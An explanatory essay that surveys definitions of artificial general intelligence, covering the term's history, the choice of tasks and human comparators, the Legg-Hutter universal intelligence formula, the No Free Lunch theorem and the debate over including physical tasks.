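# Defining and measuring generality in artificial general intelligence, from the Turing test to physical tasks

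## What "general" means in AGI and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do a wide range of tasks at about human level or better. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several of the largest AI companies have named AGI as their goal, and some government strategies refer to it. But definitions differ on which tasks the system must do and which people it must match.

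Most of these definitions involve both performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it does to a stated standard. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper better known as *Levels of AGI*, calls performance depth and generality breadth. A system can have a lot of one and very little of the other. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, played chess superbly but could do nothing else. A phone assistant that sets timers, reads out the weather, adds up a bill and partly translates a menu is broad but weak. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, draws the same contrast between pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next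 word of a text), which were general but barely articulate.

Neither quantity has a clear meaning until the definition also specifies a task set and a comparator. The task set is the collection of tasks over which the definition demands competence. The comparator is the group of people whose results set the standard, and the choice of group matters because a runner who is fast for a village school would be slow in an Olympic final.

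An invented example shows how much this matters. Three systems each attempt ten everyday tasks, including playing chess, drafting a letter, keeping a household budget and planning a trip. Each result is a percentile among ordinary adults, so a result at the 30th percentile is better than those of 30 in every 100 adults.

| System | Results | Tasks at or above the 25th percentile | Tasks at or above the 50th percentile |
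|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 99th on chess, 0 on the other nine | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Household assistant | 30th on all ten | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Office all-rounder | 60th on eight, 10th on two | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The household assistant is the most general of the three when the bar is the 25th percentile, but the least general when the bar is the median. The way the list divides up the tasks also matters. Splitting "chess" into ordinary chess, speed chess and chess endgames raises the chess program's share from 1 in 10 to 3 in 12, even though the program hasn't changed.

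Two related terms differ from AGI mainly in the level of ability they require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, with no requirement that they match people. Its predecessor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warns against confusing this with AGI and already counts several systems as general-purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level, whereas AGI need only do most cognitive work as well as humans. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" really mean superintelligence, which would shift the term's meaning from breadth of ability to level of ability.

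A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that different systems can be compared. The written part of a driving test is a benchmark for people. Embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. A robot vacuum cleaner is embodied, unlike a chatbot on a web page.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each destabilise relations between great powers. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can take a person's place in "essentially any phase of industrial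 or military operations". His examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle.

So the first definition covered a good deal of the physical world, although Gubrud was writing about replacing human intelligence in these operations and left open whether the machine must also do the physical work. Later readers can easily miss this physical scope, because *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) and *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) both quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which leaves only "operations".

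Gubrud's paper was forgotten, and the term spread from a second, independent coinage. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the coinage to 2001 and the book to 2007; Goertzel remembers 2005 for the book.) The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed an unfair description of systems like the chess computer Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" to mean that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind.

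Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the name AGI suited researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as board games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone with more limited aims.

Goertzel also liked the allusion to the "g factor", the psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities and some abilities conflict with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they plan badly.

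This is a strong argument against unlimited generality but a weak one against comparing systems by breadth. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, but holds that some systems can still be more general than others. A definition therefore needs a stated range, and nearly everyone uses the range of human abilities. That range changes over time. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist, points out in the same article that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were beyond almost everyone a few centuries ago.

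The book defined AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied complex problems and learn to solve problems unknown when the systems were built. Legg has since used a plainer definition, quoted by Kahn, in which AGI is a software agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things" that people can ordinarily do. The word "cognitive" limits the tasks to those that don't require a body.

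OpenAI's 2018 charter changed the task set again, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantages of setting the bar above human level and referring to something economists already measure. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They add that economic value seems to require deployment, but law or custom could keep a system from doing a job it is able to do, and it is odd to make its intelligence depend on whether it is deployed.

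The meaning of "most" also depends on how work is counted. Counting by hours worked gives more weight to low-paid jobs than counting by wages does, and counting by number of occupations gives a third answer. The charter also leaves open whether its definition covers manual work, which is a large part of economically valuable work.

OpenAI has used other definitions. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which names no tasks. Kahn recounts a report by The Information that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. That figure is easy to check but has almost nothing to do with generality, since one sufficiently lucrative product could reach it.

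### What a system does and how it works

Definitions of AGI fall into two groups. Capability definitions describe what a system can accomplish, while process definitions describe how it works inside, such as whether it resembles a brain, understands what it reads, or is conscious.

Most definitions are based on what a system can do, largely for practical reasons. Researchers have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could check whether a machine met a definition that required consciousness. A definition based on how a system works may also require the wrong mechanism. Morris and colleagues note that today's language models succeed without learning as humans do, which suggests that a strict likeness to the brain is unnecessary. For a similar reason, Burnell and colleagues consider only what a system accomplishes, so that their framework fits any design.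 For people concerned about jobs or safety, what a machine can do is also most of what matters.

Some definitions are hard to sort. Morris and colleagues read Gubrud's definition as partly about processes because it compares systems with the brain in complexity and speed. But Gubrud writes in the next sentences that the systems need not follow the brain's design, be conscious, or have any competence beyond what their work requires, which counts against that reading.

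The more serious complaint against capability definitions is that very different abilities can produce the same result. In Mitchell's example, a machine may pass a school or professional exam by reproducing its training data, and the score alone does not distinguish that from flexible learning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet, but would have read far less than people have and would learn better.

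Much of this complaint fits inside a capability definition, because a tester can measure learning by giving a system an unfamiliar task and counting how many examples it needs. The roboticist Murray Shanahan based his definition on learning, asking for an AI that can *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Morris and colleagues likewise treat learning new skills as a precondition of generality. Consciousness and understanding in Searle's sense remain outside a capability definition, and anyone who cares about those needs a separate word for them.

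### The choices a definer has to make

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly declared that AGI had arrived. Neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A definition that could settle such a claim requires several choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones.

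A definition of AGI first has to settle which tasks count and whom the system is compared with. Kahn responded to Legg's wording by asking which things, and which people. Suppose a program translates Portuguese legal contracts into English, clumsily. It ranks near the top among all adults, since hardly anyone can do the task at all, but near the bottom among professional translators. Both rankings are correct, so the definition has to specify which comparison to use.

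A definition of AGI also has to settle whether to include physical work, such as cooking, nursing and assembly, which is a large share of what people do. If physical work is included, a system that outperforms every office worker may not qualify as AGI, but if it is left out, a system that cannot make a cup of coffee could qualify.

Anyone defining AGI must also decide whether to treat breadth as a yes-or-no matter, with a line somewhere between narrow and general, or as a matter of degree. Definitions usually grade performance more finely than breadth. The levels that Morris and colleagues propose, for example, have six steps for performance but only two categories for breadth, narrow and general.

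A useful task set covers several domains, so a definition also has to settle how to combine the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, divides cognition into ten components and gives each a tenth of the total. Under that rule, a system with full marks on nine components and nothing on the tenth scores 90%, even if the missing component is the ability to store new memories, without which it could not hold down most jobs. Burnell and colleagues instead report ten separate results as a profile, which keeps each weakness visible but gives no overall score.

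The last choice is which test to run, such as a conversation with a judge, a set of exam questions, or tasks in a stranger's kitchen. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, thinks the "G" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". Every test covers only a sample of the task set, and it is hard to infer from that sample how a machine will do on the rest. People's abilities tend to rise and fall together, so good marks in three subjects are decent evidence about a fourth. Mitchell warns that a machine with the same exam score as a person may not be able to do the other things that person can do. A test of a machine's generality therefore has to cover far more of the task set than an exam for people would, or be backed by evidence that the machine's abilities are also correlated.

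## Choosing the tasks and the people to compare with

Researchers have defined generality in terms of every environment a computer could simulate, the tasks people can do, or the tasks a system can learn. The same machine can meet one of these definitions but not another.

### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, chose the widest range. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn that phrase into a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, such as a chess game that pays 1 for a win. An agent's score is:

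Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence".
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent collects in environment μ, on average.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some chosen "reference machine", which is roughly a choice of programming language.

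Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

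An invented case with only three environments shows how the sum works. One environment pays for pressing the same button every time, another pays for alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess. (The program lengths are far too short to be realistic.)

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
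| Alternating buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.128, which is more than 500 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a crude program that just records which actions have worked well before.

That ranking fits the intuition that a superb chess computer is not general, but the weights may favor simple environments too heavily. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, so an agent could get most of its score from puzzles far simpler than any job. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by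 decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter suggest approximations, such as testing an agent on a random sample of programs or using a complexity measure that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) continues that work and describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable". Estimates can approach the true value, but there is no general guarantee of how close they are at any stage.

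The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem because it affects what the score means. Suppose the programming language has a built-in command for chess, and chess takes 2 bits while the button games take 6 and 8. The chess program now scores 0.25 and the learner about 0.016, so their ranking reverses even though neither has changed. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

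Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum. Other reference machines give a score close to zero to AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score. One of Leike and Hutter's constructions puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's preferred first move earns nothing forever and any other first move earns full reward forever. They call the machines behind their main examples unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. The formula therefore makes the choice of task weights explicit but doesn't determine which weights to use.

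### What people can do and what they can learn

Legg and Hutter doubt that people would score especially well on their measure, since much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. Most definers of AGI start from people instead. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". (Whether to add physical tasks is a separate choice.)

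"Humans" in that phrase could mean one person or all of humanity. One person may be able to cook, drive and teach physics, but nobody can do the work of every surgeon, composer and tax lawyer. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think that writers on AGI often confuse two ideas about human ability. One is that an average educated adult can already do many things, such as planning, moving about and reasoning abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The second idea is about learning, which some definitions of AGI use as their standard.

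The best known is in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, taking account of priors (what the system knows before it starts), experience (the practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (how far the test departs from the practice). For example, if two students reach the same level of Italian after 100 hours of lessons, and one of them already spoke Spanish, the student without Spanish learned more efficiently.

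Shanahan's definition requires human breadth of learning, so it can lead to a different judgment from a definition based on present ability. For example, an assistant might do 200 tasks well but never be able to learn another, while an apprentice might do nothing on its first day but master any of those 200 tasks within a week. A company buying software for tomorrow would want the assistant, but anyone forecasting the next decade should pay more attention to the apprentice. Legg and Hutter raise the same issue about people when they ask whether a young child, who adapts quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult.

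Definitions based on learning still require a choice of tasks, because a system may learn board games in minutes but never learn to negotiate. Chollet's definition includes the phrase "over a scope of tasks" for this reason, and he accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

### The dispute over whether people are general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun then argued his case at length in the paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues.

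Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Walking feels easier than chess, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but is poor at chess by the standard of computers. They say that people call him good only because the comparison is with other people.

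The example shows that human performance at chess is far below what is possible. It is weaker evidence that the human range is narrow, because range depends on how many different things people can learn, and Carlsen's losing to a computer has little bearing on that. Echolocation, another of their examples, is better evidence of a narrow range, since bats do it well and people mostly can't.

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means succeeding in every computable environment. In his view, brains are general in the way a Turing machine is, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine in principle, which they doubt, people have limited time, memory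 and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis is right about the distinction, but the Turing-machine argument is a poor way to support it. Given unlimited time and memory, a laptop that tried every possible program in turn would also succeed eventually, and nobody would call it an AGI. The reply by Goldfeder and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it sets a standard nothing could meet. Like Gopnik's objection to general intelligence, it counts against unlimited generality but not against comparing systems by the range of tasks they can do or learn with realistic amounts of time and practice.

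Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do, which a strict comparison with people leaves out. They would measure SAI by how fast it acquires new skills. But speed of learning has to be averaged over some set of tasks, and they leave open what makes a task useful, so measuring SAI requires choosing tasks and weights, just as measuring AGI does.

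### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a truly general system is impossible because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s. David Wolpert, who proved the first of them, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average. For yes-or-no predictions, every learner would then average 50% on cases it has not yet seen.

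Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day, and a forecaster sees its state for three days and then guesses the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day records. If all of them are equally likely, the lamp is as likely to be on as off on the fourth day, whatever happened on the first three. Guessing the more common state is then right in 8 of the 16 cases, guessing the less common one is also right in 8, and no other rule can do better.

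Now suppose that lamps tend to stay as they are. "Always on" and "always off" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other 14 records share the remaining half equally. Guessing the more common state is now right 71% of the time, while guessing the opposite is right only 29% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this case.

Real problems resemble the second case much more than the first. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that data drawn uniformly at random almost never contain a pattern. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by even 21 bits is at most about one in a million, but real datasets compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also trained neural networks designed for images on tables of data, such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, which they rearranged to look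 like pictures. The networks still generalised, though the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. Problems that seem very different share enough structure for one learner to do well on many of them.

All methods can still tie on average when some problems are more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact conditions for a tie, and some unequal distributions meet them. They also argue that the classes of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet the original theorem's conditions. Wolpert adds that showing the world is non-uniform does not show which algorithm will do well in it. An algorithm succeeds to the extent that its assumptions match the problems it faces, so anyone who claims a system is general still has to test it on those problems.

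The theorem therefore rules out a system that beats all others when every conceivable task counts equally, which is not what most people mean by AGI. It does not rule out generality over the human range. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that it also does not apply to their universal measure, because the measure gives simple environments more weight, though they allowed that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can score.

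Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources, independently of the theorem. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist should do better. Their example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that problem. They doubt that an AI built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

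How much this matters depends on how much the tasks have in common. If learning one task helps with another, a broad system gets more from the same resources, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens. Goldblum and colleagues point out that one type of network, the transformer, took over many tasks that once had specially designed systems. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a broad system could match the specialists by containing specialised parts and sending each request to the right one. Under a capability definition, that system would count as general because it could both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry.

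### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

If the weights matter this much, they should be part of the definition. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the family of tasks, how likely each task is (the task distribution), how to score performance, and the budget of time, computing power and other resources.

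Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of short tasks and 40% of projects that take months. If short tasks make up 90% of the task distribution and long projects make up the rest, its overall success rate is 89.5%. If short tasks make up 40%, the rate is 62%. With a pass mark of 80%, the system would pass under the first distribution and fail under the second.

Majumdar proves that the verdict can change with the distribution, but the proof uses an extreme case. It puts all the weight on one task that the system does well, then all of it on one that the system does badly. A distribution with a single task has no breadth, so the proof shows little about how much verdicts would vary among distributions that someone might seriously propose.

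Majumdar's further conclusion, that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy a system's status as AGI, goes beyond the proof. The proof moves weight onto a task the system fails, and the amount moved has to exceed the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks. A system that never fails on the original distribution still passes after 4% of the weight moves to a task it can't do. A shift of just over 1% is enough to disqualify a system that already fails on 4%. Requiring a comfortable margin would reduce this fragility, as would checking that the result holds under several plausible sets of weights.

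### Which people to compare with

The choice of people to compare a machine with changes the verdict as much as the task weights do. In an invented example, a machine scores 75 out of 100 for writing a letter, 70 for fixing a program, 65 for reading an X-ray and 60 for composing a fugue.

| Comparator | Letter | Program | X-ray | Fugue | Tasks on which the machine does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
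| Typical adult, chosen at random | 60 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| One well-educated adult, a lawyer | 80 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Typical skilled adult for each task | 70 | 65 | 80 | 75 | 2 of 4 |
| Best expert for each task | 98 | 97 | 96 | 99 | 0 of 4 |

Discussions of AGI use all four comparators, explicitly or implicitly. "Human-level", without further qualification, suggests the typical adult. Hendrycks's team requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, meaning people who have the skill in question. SAI would have to learn to exceed humans at anything they can do, which means beating the best expert in every field.

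Adding specialised tasks, such as translating Portuguese contracts, makes the test harder if the machine is compared with experts, but easier if it is compared with the typical adult, whom it can outperform with only a little competence at each task.

Comparing a machine with skilled adults avoids that problem but sets a standard no human being could meet, because nobody is a competent programmer, radiologist and composer as well as everything else on a long list. A machine that matched the typical practitioner at every task would be far broader than any individual. That may be acceptable in a definition about replacing workers, since employers compare a machine with the people who do each job. If the claim is that a machine is as versatile as a person, one well-educated adult is a fairer comparison. The combined abilities of the best experts are a better standard for superintelligence than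 for AGI.

Majumdar objects that "human" is not a well-defined comparator, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and have no fixed budget of resources. This is a good reason to reject "human-level" as a complete definition, but whoever writes the definition can supply most of what is missing by stating which people to sample, how much time they get and which tools they may use. These details can determine the result. The standard is very different if an accountant has a spreadsheet rather than a pencil, or if a radiologist has ten minutes with each X-ray and the patient's earlier scans rather than ten seconds with the X-ray alone.

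## Deciding whether physical tasks belong in the definition

If the comparator is a skilled adult for each task, the task set could include plumbing, nursing and bricklaying as well as writing letters and reading X-rays. Many definitions of AGI leave such physical tasks out. The argument over whether they should is hard to follow because people often run three claims together:

- The acquisition claim is that a machine needs a body to become intelligent. This is also known as the embodiment thesis.
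- The scope claim is that physical competence is part of what "general" means.
- The evidence claim is that doing physical tasks well is good evidence of intelligence.

Any one of these could be true while the other two are false. Suppose machines can pick up common sense only by handling objects, but engineers can then copy the result onto a server with no body. The acquisition claim would be true, yet a definition could still ignore physical tasks, since the copy would do just as well on all other tasks. Morris and colleagues think a body may turn out to be necessary for learning some of what cognitive tasks require, but they don't make physical ability a condition of AGI.

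The scope claim depends on what the definition is for. A labour ministry that wants to know when jobs will disappear might define AGI as a system that can do any paid job, and that has to include bricklaying. The ministry has no reason to care whether the machine learned from videos or on a building site, or whether bricklaying takes intelligence. (A dishwasher cleans plates very well with no intelligence at all.)

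Physical tasks can also be evidence of general intelligence without being part of its definition. A police officer asks a driver to walk in a straight line to find out whether the driver is drunk. Similarly, someone who cares only about reasoning could ask a robot to cook in a stranger's kitchen, because that takes planning and common sense as well as a steady grip.

Tan and Jaiswal's short essay *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (2023) makes all three claims. It argues that AGI cannot emerge without a body, that AGI would be much less useful or meaningful if it could not act in the real world, and that most discerning AI researchers would not be fully convinced by a system until it had operated a robot for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings. The arguments for these claims vary considerably in strength.

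### Whether intelligence needs a body

Tan and Jaiswal's main argument for the acquisition claim is that language only describes the world and always leaves something out. They ask how a system could explain whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. Any explanation in words ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without getting ill. That is true, but it shows only that somebody must have eaten bananas. A machine could rely on those people's reports, as a doctor relies on patients' reports of symptoms the doctor has never had.

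Researchers trained a language model on nothing but lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that they could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. Some people took this as a sign that language models build an inner model of the world. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel replies that Othello is a game of symbols, which two people could play with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. The Othello model had also learned some shortcuts that don't hold in every game, such as treating one square as empty unless its move came before a neighbouring square's in the list. Spiegel conjectures that language models similarly learn rules about words in place of an understanding of things.

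He therefore wants AI whose perception and action develop together through contact with an environment, and he doesn't expect joining separate models of text, images and movement to produce AGI in the near term. Progress by models without bodies counts against the strongest version of this view. In the tests Hendrycks's team ran for *A Definition of AGI*, the score for solving unfamiliar problems rose from 0 out of 10 for GPT-4 to 7 out of 10 for GPT-5. Some abilities, especially physical ones, may still require a body.

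The acquisition claim matters less to someone writing a definition, though, than the attention it gets suggests. A capability definition is based on what a system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. If Spiegel is right, developers will have to build robots, or at least simulated ones, to reach AGI. That would be important advice for them, but it would not change what counts as AGI.

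### The case for leaving physical tasks out

Morris and colleagues set out six principles for definitions of AGI. In the September 2025 version of their paper, the third is "Focus on Cognitive and Metacognitive, but not Physical, Tasks". They use "cognitive" to mean non-physical. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues write that physical ability "increases a system's generality" but should not be a prerequisite for AGI.

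Most definitions of AGI already concentrate on cognitive tasks, and the physical abilities of AI systems seem to lag behind their other abilities. Neither point is much of a reason to leave physical tasks out of the definition. The first is a convention, and the second is about current machines rather than generality. If machines lagged behind at arithmetic, few people would conclude that the definition could leave out arithmetic.

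The framework also does not quite follow the principle. Its "General" column covers a "wide range of non-physical tasks", so a system that learned to cook, drive and lay bricks would keep the same rating, even though it had become more general by the principle's wording.

Hendrycks's team gives a better reason in *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out motor skills and the sense of touch because it aims to assess the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". (Actuators are the parts that move a machine, such as motors and grippers.) If two copies of one program control a cheap robot and an expensive one, the expensive robot will probably do more chores, but it would be odd to call its copy of the program more intelligent.

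In practice, the division between mental and physical tasks is less clear. The same framework gives one point out of 100 to each of two kinds of reaction time and one to speed with a mouse pointer. In one example item, the system must draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds. These tests measure motor skill in people, but a program can take them without physical movement because the mouse is virtual. In this case, the framework separates tasks that a system can do through a computer from tasks that it can't, rather than mind from body. Hendrycks's team lists the omission of bodily skill among the framework's limitations and notes that the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences includes such skill.

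Another argument is that physical ability can't be necessary for general intelligence, because Stephen Hawking could barely move for much of his career and nobody doubted his intelligence. This is a convincing reply to the claim that a mind without a working body is not intelligent. But the same reasoning would remove sight and hearing from the definition, since blind people and deaf people have general intelligence too, yet Hendrycks's team gives each of those senses a tenth of the total score. Tan and Jaiswal similarly argue that if movement is excluded as "robotics, not AGI", vision and language could be excluded too, leaving only abstract reasoning.

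The comparison with paralysis also fits some machines better than others. A chatbot with no robot attached is in something like Hawking's position because it has no means of acting physically, but a program that controls a working robot arm and keeps knocking over the cup has the means to act and lacks the skill.

The most practical argument for leaving physical tasks out of the definition is that the date of AGI shouldn't depend on progress in hardware. Suppose that in 2030 a program could do any household chore if it had a good enough mechanical hand, but nobody builds the hand until 2035. A definition that requires the chores to be done would date AGI to 2035, although the program hadn't changed in five years. Morris and colleagues already refuse to make AGI depend on deployment, and a missing hand is much the same kind of obstacle as a missing licence. But this argument only applies to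 chores that existing robots are physically unable to do.

### The case for putting them in

Moving well takes a great deal of computation, but people do it with so little effort that they don't notice how difficult it is. Tasks that people find easy are often hard for computers, and vice versa. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the contrast Goldfeder and colleagues draw between walking and chess is an example of it.

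Opening a door is a good example. Xue, He and colleagues (2025) remark in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* that humanoid robots could do backflips and kung fu before they could open doors using only an ordinary colour camera. The robot has to find the handle while its camera is moving, turn the handle against a spring, follow the door's arc and stay upright as the hinge pushes back. Its control program has to issue new commands 50 times a second.

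Xue and colleagues trained this program entirely in simulation and varied the simulated doors' appearance in different ways. With no variation, it opened 10.8% of lever doors that opened away from the robot. With the full range of textures and lighting, it opened 85.8%. The robot's joints and motors were the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from what the program had learned. This result counts against excluding door-opening on the grounds that it measures actuators.

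Goldfeder and colleagues object to Hassabis's phrase "any cognitive task that humans can do" because it seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion, and they conclude that the definition isn't really general. As it stands, this argument would count against every usable definition, since they all exclude something. The better question is whether the line between cognitive and physical tasks is a sensible one.

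The line between physical and cognitive tasks is blurry. Driving is a physical task, but a motor can easily turn a wheel and press two pedals. Most of the difficulty is in seeing what is on the road and predicting what other drivers will do. People who sign use their hands throughout a conversation, but it would be strange to treat signing as less cognitive than speaking. Many jobs also mix the two. A vet may read a dog's notes, feel its abdomen, decide partly from what they felt that it needs an operation, and then operate.

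Spiegel thinks AGI has to be general across all domains, so a complete definition must include physical problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. This is closer to an assertion about what "general" means than to an argument. A defender of cognitive definitions can answer that they mean generality over cognitive tasks, but they should then say "cognitive" every time, including in the headline.

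Paid work strengthens the scope claim. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, who proposed in 2005 that human-level AI should be able to do "the tasks for which humans get paid". Construction, farming, cleaning, nursing and most of manufacturing depend on physical tasks. Anyone who uses a definition without these tasks to predict when machines could replace human labour will get the wrong date. Hendrycks's team uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. That is a reasonable solution as long as readers don't mistake a claim about AGI for a claim about replacement.

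### Testing the actuator argument

Researchers can find out how much of a robot's failure is due to its body by keeping the robot the same and changing who controls it. If a person operating the robot by remote control can do a chore and an AI controlling it can't, the motors and grippers were good enough, and the failure has some other cause.

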